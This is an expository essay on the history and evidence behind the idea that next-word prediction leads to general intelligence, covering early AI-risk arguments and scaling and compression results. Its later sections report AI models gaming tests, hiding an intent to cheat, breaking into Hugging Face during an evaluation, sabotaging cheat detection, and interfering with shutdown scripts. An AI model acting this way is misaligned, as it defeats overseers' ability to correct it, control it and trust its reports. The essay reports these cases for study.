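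Sutskever stated the fuller argument in interviews after ChatGPT made language models famous. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he called text a projection of the world. He said that a network can summarise the statistics of text really well only by learning some representation of the process that produced it. His example was a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit, and the reader must have solved the crime to predict the next word.

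The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection to Sutskever that a program trained to predict what people write can only match people. Sutskever answered that people's behaviour follows from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, which a good predictor has to model. He said one could then ask the predictor what a person with much greater insight would do, and it could extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This extrapolation is the weakest step in the argument, because the network has no examples of such a person to learn from and nothing in its training corrects a bad extrapolation. Sutskever himself thought it quite likely that next-token prediction in exactly its current form would not be what became AGI.

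He gave a more technical version in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, for which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* provides a transcript. The puzzle was why training on one objective, prediction, should help with another, such as classifying reviews. Let X be a large body of unlabelled data and Y the data for the task one cares about. A good compressor C that handles both together can use patterns in X to shorten Y:

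$$|C(X,Y)| \;\le\; |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

The difference between the two sides measures the structure that X and Y share. Suppose X is the Amazon reviews and Y is the set of 6,920 Stanford labels. Without X, each label takes 1 bit to encode. A predictor that has learned from X to guess labels with 92% accuracy, and that assigns 92% probability to each guess, needs only about 0.4 bits per label, which saves about 4,100 bits in total.

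The ideal compressor in this argument is the Kolmogorov compressor, which is uncomputable. No other compressor can beat it by more than about the length of that compressor's own program. Sutskever compared training a neural network to searching through small programs, and suggested that larger networks come closer to the ideal.

The guarantee applies to the ideal compressor, and a real network can fall short on the bits that matter. The Amazon reviews take about 43 billion bits, so a compressor could miss the 4,100 bits entirely and still come within about a ten-millionth of the best possible total. OpenAI's network found sentiment because sentiment also helps compress the reviews. Sutskever acknowledged that much of what GPT models do can be explained without the theory, and that the theory does not explain why a simple weighted sum should be enough to read off what a network has learned,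 as OpenAI did to find the sentiment unit. He cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment as further evidence for the theory. In it, networks that predicted the next pixel of an image better also classified images better, though they did not quite match the best methods of the time.

Sutskever said in the talk, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, that the ideas went back to 2016 and had shaped his thinking. That may well be true, but the 2017 paper does not use these ideas to explain its result. He has since become more critical of existing models, telling Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

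### Amodei's memo on computing power

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, also describes an early internal memo on these ideas, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Looking back in 2026, he told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, and that clever new methods matter very little compared with seven things. These are the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two that concern keeping the calculations numerically stable.

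Amodei said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, which would put it in mid-2018. The review *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that he has revised his views in hindsight. But by his own account, the memo also covered robotics and game-playing and treated reinforcement learning as an equally good objective, so it was not a prediction about language models specifically.

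In the earlier interview, which Patel published in 2023 as *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said he had formed his views between 2014 and 2017, first from speech recognition. Sutskever had told him when they met that the models "just want to learn". Amodei's reasoning about text was similar to Sutskever's. If a story says that Mary left something in a room and Chuck removed it while she was away, a program that predicts what Mary thinks has to keep track of her false belief.

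Amodei, when asked what he would blame if progress stopped, named the training objective. The words that matter most in expert programming, for example, may be so rare that they add little to the total loss, and the network may learn them poorly in favour of more common ones. He thought this unlikely, but Mahoney's compression test had the same difficulty with arithmetic.

### GPT-1

The direct successor to the sentiment experiment appeared in June 2018. Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer of 117 million parameters, later known as GPT-1, and the reviews with about 7,000 unpublished books. They trained it to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then trained the whole network a little further on labelled examples of each task, instead of reading off its internal activations as in the sentiment experiment. It beat the best previous results on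 9 of 12 tasks, including answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The 2017 paper said it was unrealistic to expect a network trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 was trained on that sort of book and scored 91.3% on the Stanford sentences, about the same as the network trained on 82 million reviews. The comparison is not quite fair, because extra training on labelled sentences helped GPT-1, but one network could now handle many kinds of task.

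This persuaded Amodei about language. He described a model that predicts text well as "halfway to everywhere", because a little more training could adapt it to logic or translation. According to a history quoted in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, GPT-1 "barely received any attention", but OpenAI gave Radford more computing power, which he and his colleagues used to train GPT-2 on text from the web.

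## Why AI-risk writers expected a reinforcement learning agent

When OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, most people who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI expected advanced systems to be agents, programs that choose actions to reach a goal. By 2016 they usually had in mind an agent that learns from rewards, by reinforcement learning. Very few expected the first broadly capable systems to be text predictors.

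### Intelligence as the pursuit of goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In his talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. This definition applied whether the system's builders used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

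"The Basic AI Drives" (2008), by Stephen Omohundro, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot with the goal of winning games would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win while it is off. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. It says, roughly, that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it gave every outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and then chose the action a with the highest value of

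$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

An agent that breaks this rule can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and end up where they started with less money. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove such faults in itself.

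Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chess robot will win 500 more games if it stays on, and that there is a 10% chance its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 500, or 450, wins. If it disables the switch, and doing so takes as long as winning one game, it can expect 499. The robot resists being switched off because of U, which counts wins. A text predictor supplies the prediction P without any U, so Omohundro's argument applies to it only if something gives it a goal.

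The theorem also does not show that an agent with consistent preferences will have dangerous goals, such as winning as many games as possible. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute he had co-founded, used a broader term than "agent". In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) described AIs as "optimization processes", a class that also includes natural selection. He warned readers not to expect humanlike motives, since two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He compared the early hope that a layered neural network would turn out to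 be intelligent to alchemy, because nobody could say how it would become intelligent. He also feared that researchers might build AI by piling up working algorithms without understanding the result. That fairly describes how companies built large language models, though he did not suggest that the algorithms would predict text.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises one of his scenarios, in which an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system and the people in it into computing machinery for the task. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so prediction was only one part of it.

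AI-risk writers expected general intelligence to arrive as an agent largely because of how they defined intelligence. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* grants that in everyday use the word often means something like thinking speed, but its own definition also requires the rational pursuit of goals, so someone with a high IQ and no self-control may not qualify. Hutter's AIXI, the formal ideal that many of these writers had in mind, chooses actions to maximise reward, and a prediction does not raise an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence unless the agent uses it.

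### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recognition into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Yudkowsky used the proposal in his chapter as an example of technical failure. He wrote that a network might class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a human smile, and that a superintelligence with that reward might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

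Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He also thought Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, and he named Legg and Hutter among those who used it. The two men disagreed about the framework itself in an email exchange that June, reproduced in Hibbard (2006), *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard believed that human brains work by reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky replied that what he would call reinforcement learning "is not, in fact, adequate to intelligence".

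Yudkowsky used the smiley faces to distinguish being able to tell two things apart from classifying them as somebody wishes. Suppose the training examples mark three human smiles as positive and some dogs, cats and boats as negative. The rule "a smiling person" fits all of them, and so does "anything with two dots above an upturned curve". A cleverer learner can tell the two rules apart, but the examples don't show which one the trainer meant. Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same classification.

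Hibbard later conceded a different error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He accepted that a machine rewarded for human satisfaction could increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in 2005.

### Games as the model

The successes of DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded in 2010, made reinforcement learning the obvious candidate for reaching general intelligence. In 2013 its researchers trained a network to play Atari games using only the screen and the score, and in 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

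AlphaGo began with a network trained on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, which it did correctly 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning then improved the network through play against earlier versions of itself. But in October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from its own games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It now looked as if better agents would not need to imitate people.

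That lesson depended on easily repeated trials, which LeCun had pointed out are missing outside games, and on rules that determine exactly who won. OpenAI had tried to move beyond games in December 2016 with Universe, software that let agents operate games and websites with a keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on such agents there, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the attempt had come far too early. An agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, and the networks of the time had learned too little about the world to do better.

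In 2011, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster delayed progress. He also called AI the greatest existential risk of the century. When an interviewer asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceives and transfer its understanding between games.

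At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned, and to solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 learned versions of each ability existed, but in separate systems. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato combined most of them in one network, which held conversations, captioned images, played Atari games and moved a robot arm. Gato learned by predicting the next item in recorded text and behaviour, without any training by reward.

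Shane Legg still gives even odds for 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His date has held up much better than the milestone he predicted. Language models could already write essays and programs when game-playing systems such as DeepMind's MuZero still had to learn every game from scratch.

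### Safety problems for agents

The first AI safety research agenda that mainstream machine learning researchers took seriously was also about agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) chose to discuss accidents that researchers could study with existing methods rather than superintelligence. They gave the "increasing promise of reinforcement learning" as the first reason such accidents would matter more. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech recognisers, had relatively little potential to cause harm.

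They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Four of them hardly arise for a network that only learns to predict a fixed body of text:

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A text predictor in training |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Its only output is a probability |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it cannot see it | It cannot change the text that determines its score |
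| Scalable oversight | Has to know whether a stray phone belongs to someone, but can rarely ask | The text supplies the right answer for every word |
| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | It tries no actions |
| Change of surroundings | Uses office habits on a factory floor | It predicts unfamiliar kinds of text badly |

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that there were methods other than reinforcement learning and supervised learning, and expected similar problems with those. Amodei was already impressed by networks that learn from large amounts of data, so the paper's use of a robot as an example does not show that he had ruled out prediction.

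DeepMind turned problems of this kind into small games. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Legg co-authored, describes agents placed on grids of squares. The agent saw its reward, while the researchers used a hidden performance score to judge whether it had behaved as they intended.

In one grid, the agent has to move a box out of its way. In the version described by *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight down earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because nobody can then move the box back. Going round to push it sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward therefore chooses the route its designers dislike. Another grid has a square that freezes the agent half the time, and a button that turns off the freezing. Pressing the button takes only four extra steps, so a reward-maximiser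 that needs to reach the goal will press it, much as Omohundro's robot would. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a garden where the agent can use a bucket to make every tomato plant look watered.

Leike and colleagues ran two leading reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. Failure was almost inevitable in grids like the one with the box, because the agents had no way to learn about the hidden score. Researchers now run language models through the same grids. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also recasts five of them as office jobs, such as moving a database or handling customer tickets. Unlike A2C, a language model was at least trained on text about what people object to.

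### Oracles and tools

Some writers before 2018 did consider systems that only answer questions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford, published "Thinking Inside the Box", which analyzed such systems under the name oracle AI. They concluded that an oracle would be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, since it might persuade its keepers to release it and people might misuse its answers. They mostly treated the oracle as a confined agent with its own aims, which its designers would have to control.

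Even an oracle whose only aim is accuracy can cause harm when people act on its forecasts. Suppose investors ask how likely a bank is to fail this week. If nobody sees the answer, the chance is 1%. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 99%, depositors take out their money and the bank fails 99 times in 100. Both forecasts are exactly right and have the same average log loss, 0.08 bits, so scoring the oracle on accuracy does not favour the harmless one. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed hiding the oracle's answer at random and rewarding it only when the answer is hidden. Its best strategy would then be to forecast what happens when nobody reads the forecast.

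A language model avoids this difficulty in pretraining because the text it predicts already exists. The difficulty can return when people publish what the model writes and developers train its successor on that text.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more direct challenge in May 2012. In a critique of the Singularity Institute, he complained that it neglected the difference between agents and tools. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. He argued that a far more intelligent program could work the same way, by calculating which action would best serve some purpose and showing its reasoning to a person, who then decides.

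Yudkowsky replied the next month that the comparison fails for problems much harder than route planning. People can check a route at a glance, but they could not check a superhuman plan for curing a disease. The program would have to choose which few facts about the plan to show them, and to choose well it would need a model of its readers. If it selects the explanation that works best on them, it is already optimising its effect on people. This is a strong objection to a tool that searches for the best plan, but a weaker one to a program that does not search for anything. Neither man discussed a system that learns by predicting text.

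Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that the distinction between tools and agents would not last. A tool has to wait for a person, so a company with an agent will outcompete a company with a tool wherever speed matters. He also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how to spend their computing time. For example, a player who can choose each x can find a number between 1 and 1,024 with ten questions of the form "is it larger than x?". If x is picked at random, ten questions leave about 170 candidates on average.

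Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, came closest to anticipating what followed. In a November 2016 post on what he called prosaic AI, he argued that researchers should prepare for AGI that comes from scaling up known methods, without new insight into intelligence. He thought a large neural network might reproduce people's quick judgements, and that it might then reach human-level thinking if researchers added memory and attention and trained the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning. He did not single out text as the place to start.

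That month Christiano also argued that a perfect predictor might be unsafe. Solomonoff's sum over programs includes programs that simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings in one of them might work out that somebody elsewhere uses Solomonoff's predictor for important decisions. They could make their universe's output match that person's data for years, then change it when it suited them. He thought such programs could outweigh the one that correctly models the data's source, which needs many bits to specify where in our universe the data come from.

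If the honest program were 1,000 bits long and the manipulators' 990, theirs would have 1,024 times the weight, and the predictor would rely on it almost completely. When its forecast failed, the predictor would drop it after a loss of about 10 bits. Solomonoff's bound on the total loss would still hold, because it limits the number of errors, not the harm a single error does. The argument is speculative because it assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, and nobody has seen this kind of manipulation in a real compressor.

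### What became general first

A few people expected prediction to come before agency. Tim Tyler, a British programmer who wrote online, distinguished two routes to machine intelligence. Narrow systems might gradually broaden, or general forecasting systems might grow more powerful. He called the second scenario "forecasting first" and promoted it partly for technical reasons and partly because it got "so little air time and attention".

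Around 2010 Tyler discussed compression with Daniel Burfoot, who also considered it the best measure of understanding but wanted to build specialised compressors. No program can compress every kind of data, so any good compressor has to exploit some regularity in its data. Burfoot thought that general-purpose compressors were far out of reach, and that to compress text well, people should study grammar and the forms of words and build what they learned into the program. He attributed to Tyler, Hutter and Legg the view that one should find a general method and apply it to text, and that tests on simple problems would be enough to prove the method. Tyler answered that narrow systems had virtues too, since each encodes a little of a more general intelligence, but that a general system could build whatever narrow ones people needed.

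Tyler was right about the order and closer to the truth about the method. The transformer has no built-in grammar, and companies use much the same design for text, images and sound. Compressors of Burfoot's type did well in the Hutter Prize, where the winners wrote lists of word types by hand, but they led to nothing more general. Burfoot was right, though, that progress would come from large collections of one kind of data. Small test problems would not have shown what a transformer can learn from the web.

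The AI-risk writers who expected a reinforcement learning agent were wrong about which kind of system would become general first. By 2020 GPT-3, trained only to predict the next word, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, while the best reinforcement learning agents still played games.

In an April 2023 post, "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as 221, 13, 17. The author only had to multiply 13 by 17, but a program that reads from left to right has to factor 221 to predict what follows. Likewise, the results section of a scientific paper was written by someone who had seen the results, but the predictor has to foresee them. This is a better answer than Sutskever's appeal to an imaginary wiser person to the objection that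 a program which learns from human text can only match people, because a program can score better on ordinary training text by exceeding the author. But the argument shows only that superhuman ability would improve the score. No known training method would teach a program to factor the products of large primes, and such passages are too rare to affect the average loss much.

### Where the goals came from

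Omohundro and Bostrom pictured a machine with a single goal, but a language model that has only been pretrained will continue a speech by a saint or a murderer, whichever it is given. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published "Simulators", which argued that none of the old categories of agent, oracle and tool fits such a system. Janus compared GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine how things develop without favouring any outcome. The characters in the text may have goals, and the predictor can in principle write a character with any goal, within the limits of its ability. Pretraining rewards each guess only for matching the next word, so it gives the network no direct incentive to steer a conversation.

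This explains why the same model can be helpful under one prompt and hostile under another. It explains less about the products most people use, because developers train them further to play one character consistently.

The method for that training came largely from the researchers who had expected agents. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. A second network learned to predict these judgements and supplied the reward. *Concrete Problems* had described the kind of failure that occurred in one early experiment, where a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to the judges to be grasping it.

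OpenAI later used the method to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, and the same fault appeared. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models often produce text that gets a very high score from the learned reward but that people rate badly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, a model may write long explanations because its reward has come to associate length with quality. The textbook calls reward hacking, the exploitation of such loopholes, "a practical daily issue".

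Hibbard and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Current models can distinguish a smiley from a smiling person and explain why people would not want a galaxy full of smileys. They learned this from prediction, before any training on rewards, which supports Hibbard's view that a capable machine would pick up the human consensus. But Yudkowsky's argument was about which behavior a reward reinforces, and a model that knows what people want can still learn to do whatever scores well.

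### What made predictors act

For their first few years, language models were close to the tools Karnofsky had described, since they wrote an answer and a person decided what to do with it. Gwern's prediction then came true quickly. In 2023 programmers began to feed a model's output back to it in a loop and let it run commands, but these early agents usually got stuck. From 2024 developers trained models by reinforcement learning on programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check, and this became a large share of training. The models had already learned to predict code, so the order was the reverse of the one OpenAI had tried with Universe.

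Agents trained this way have shown some of the behaviour that the older literature led people to expect. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that one of their reasoning models, while training on programming tasks, sometimes made the tests pass without doing the work, and wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised such statements, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring program, and in under 1% on a broader set. METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

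A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that the underlying predictor still affects a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage code for detecting cheating about 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same in both cases, so a theory in which behaviour depends only on reward cannot easily explain the difference. Janus's account explains it by the effect of the surrounding text on what kind of character would take an action.

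In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, directly tested Omohundro's prediction about off switches. It gave models a series of arithmetic problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down their computer. The model o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and traced it to conflicting instructions, since the model had also been told to finish the problems. The model stopped interfering once they made clear that the shutdown took priority.

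Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted shutdown whatever its instructions said, because being shut down would stop it from winning more games. Palisade later found that several models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes interfere with shutdown even when the instructions explicitly forbid it, and that changing the wording can greatly affect how often they do. This looks more like an excessive tendency to finish the task, which reinforcement learning rewards, than a lasting drive to survive. Both could be equally hard to stop in a system with enough access.

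## Tests since 2018 of whether better prediction brings greater ability

Before 2018, text predictors were too weak to test whether better prediction brought intelligence. Developers have since trained models with under a million to hundreds of billions of parameters, and researchers have compared how well each predicts text with what else it can do. Models that predict better can usually do more, but a model's abilities can also change greatly while its predictions stay the same.

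### Smooth losses and uneven skills

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a next-word predictor with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Its researchers tested it on tasks without further training by writing prompts that the answer would naturally follow, such as an article followed by "TL;DR:" to get a summary. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 did at least as well as three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It also translated some French, although OpenAI had tried to filter out non-English pages and only about 10 MB of French remained in the training data. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

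In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how a model's loss depends on its size, its training text and the computing it uses. If text and training time do not run short, the loss per token of a model with N parameters follows

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

Each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by about 5%. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. By the formula, its loss should be about 30% lower than GPT-2's. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. The gains are small but regular enough for a developer to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

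The formula does not predict skills. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few worked sums in the prompt and then a new one to solve. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, and the version with 175 billion got nearly all of them right. The larger version's loss was only about 12% lower, according to the scaling law for computing. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Predicting the answers to sums correctly saves a compressor very few bits, as with Mahoney's example, so a small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement in arithmetic.

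Some of the suddenness with which new abilities appear comes from how tests are scored. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford pointed out in 2023 that many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it will get 33% right, and at 95% it will get 77% right.

DeepMind revised the scaling laws in 2022. Kaplan's team had advised using most extra computing to train larger models, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the model. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, which was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored higher on MMLU,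 a test of school and university subjects (67.6% against 60.0%). This supports the measurement claim, because the model that predicted better was also more able, even though it was a quarter of the size.

The claim that prediction is a route to general intelligence gained even more support in these years. OpenAI's engineers trained models only to lower their loss on ordinary text, and the models could then translate and do arithmetic without being trained specifically for either.

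### Text models as compressors of pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained on text had learned to find patterns in other kinds of data. They assembled a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and gave the models 2,048 bytes at a time, with one byte for each pixel in the images. An arithmetic coder used the models' predictions to compress the data. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The ordinary compression programs could use the whole file at once.

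| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, a stronger general program | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG, made for pictures | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
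| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The largest Chinchilla compressed text, pictures and speech better than every ordinary program. (The paper's abstract gives even better figures for pictures and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Its result on text, equivalent to 0.66 bits per character, may be partly due to memorization, since its training data included Wikipedia. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results on pictures and speech, where the model had to predict each patch using regularities in the part it had already seen. The small transformer trained on Wikipedia could not do this at all, and made the pictures more than twice as large.

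This is some evidence that predicting a wide enough range of text teaches a network to predict in general, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does. However, the test on pictures was not hard, because PNG dates from the 1990s and newer formats compress photographs better.

The last column includes the model's size, as the Hutter Prize does, and with the largest Chinchilla the gigabyte grows to 140 times its original size. Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers of several sizes and found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more to the total than they remove from the compressed data. Ordinary scaling laws show no such turning point because they are based only on the loss.

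### Bits per character and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the measurement claim most directly in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models from many developers needed to encode web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. They compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

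To make the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues used the most recent text they could get, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They also gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes prediction easier and the benchmark questions are short. They ran all the benchmarks with the same code and tested only base models, which have had no training after pretraining, reasoning that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text.

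The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. Average scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points, not much more than the difference a change of prompt can cause. Mixtral and Jamba, whose designs differ from a standard transformer, also fitted the line.

The correlation depended on the type of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with bits per character on web pages, or general knowledge scores with bits per character on code. Mahoney wanted to measure intelligence as a whole by compression of a single file, but a model's compression score on an encyclopedia is a fairly poor guide to its programming ability.

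Another limit is that all 31 models had learned in much the same way, from large and probably overlapping bodies of text. Models with more parameters and more training usually have both a lower loss and higher scores, so the correlation alone does not show that lower loss causes higher scores. Huang and colleagues included no program like the Hutter Prize winners. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because the training data for those models seemed to include some of the benchmark questions.

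Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding part with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected the benchmarks, because some base models returned empty or badly formatted answers to questions they could have solved. They therefore briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples of the expected format. On one benchmark, the small model StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers before this training and 1 after it. They also tested more programming languages and more tasks, such as repairing and explaining code.

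The correlation then returned, at −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score. This means that equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needing 0.50 bits per character scores 20 and one needing 0.45 scores 30. A model needing 0.40 would score 40 on a straight line and 45 on this curve. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing both fits, so it needs a test on new models, but either fit supports the measurement claim for base models on matching text. If the curve is right, the same saving in bits adds more points for a model that already predicts well.

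### How predictable English is

Shannon thought that English becomes little more predictable once a reader knows about a hundred preceding characters. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data instead fit a curve in which the entropy per character keeps falling, in proportion to one over the square root of the length of the context. By that rule, going from 100 characters of context to 10,000 would cut the entropy tenfold, and an endless text would have almost no new information per character.

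Large language models can play Shannon's game with far longer contexts than a person would tolerate. *LLMZip* (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B to estimate a new upper bound on the entropy of English. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on long web pages. With 100 characters of context, their estimates fell within Shannon's limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The estimates were still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts. Scheibner and colleagues conclude that the entropy at that length is less than half a bit per character. Poetry took more bits per character, and its estimates did seem to level off.

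The figures could be too low for English in general, because the models may have trained on some of the pages used to test them. Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the difference between kinds of text comes from the writing and how much from what the models had trained on.

Two of the four models have only about a billion parameters, and they also beat Mahoney's old threshold of 1.3 bits per character without being generally intelligent. These results don't refute the claim that prediction is sufficient for general intelligence, because that claim concerns a nearly perfect predictor.

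In practice, a good predictor can also compress poorly. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) tested one of those small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, on eight widely spoken languages. Traditional programs did considerably better. Relative to the best of them, the model did more than three times worse on other languages than on English. It also predicted some data sets more accurately than others but compressed them less well, which should not happen with an exact coder.

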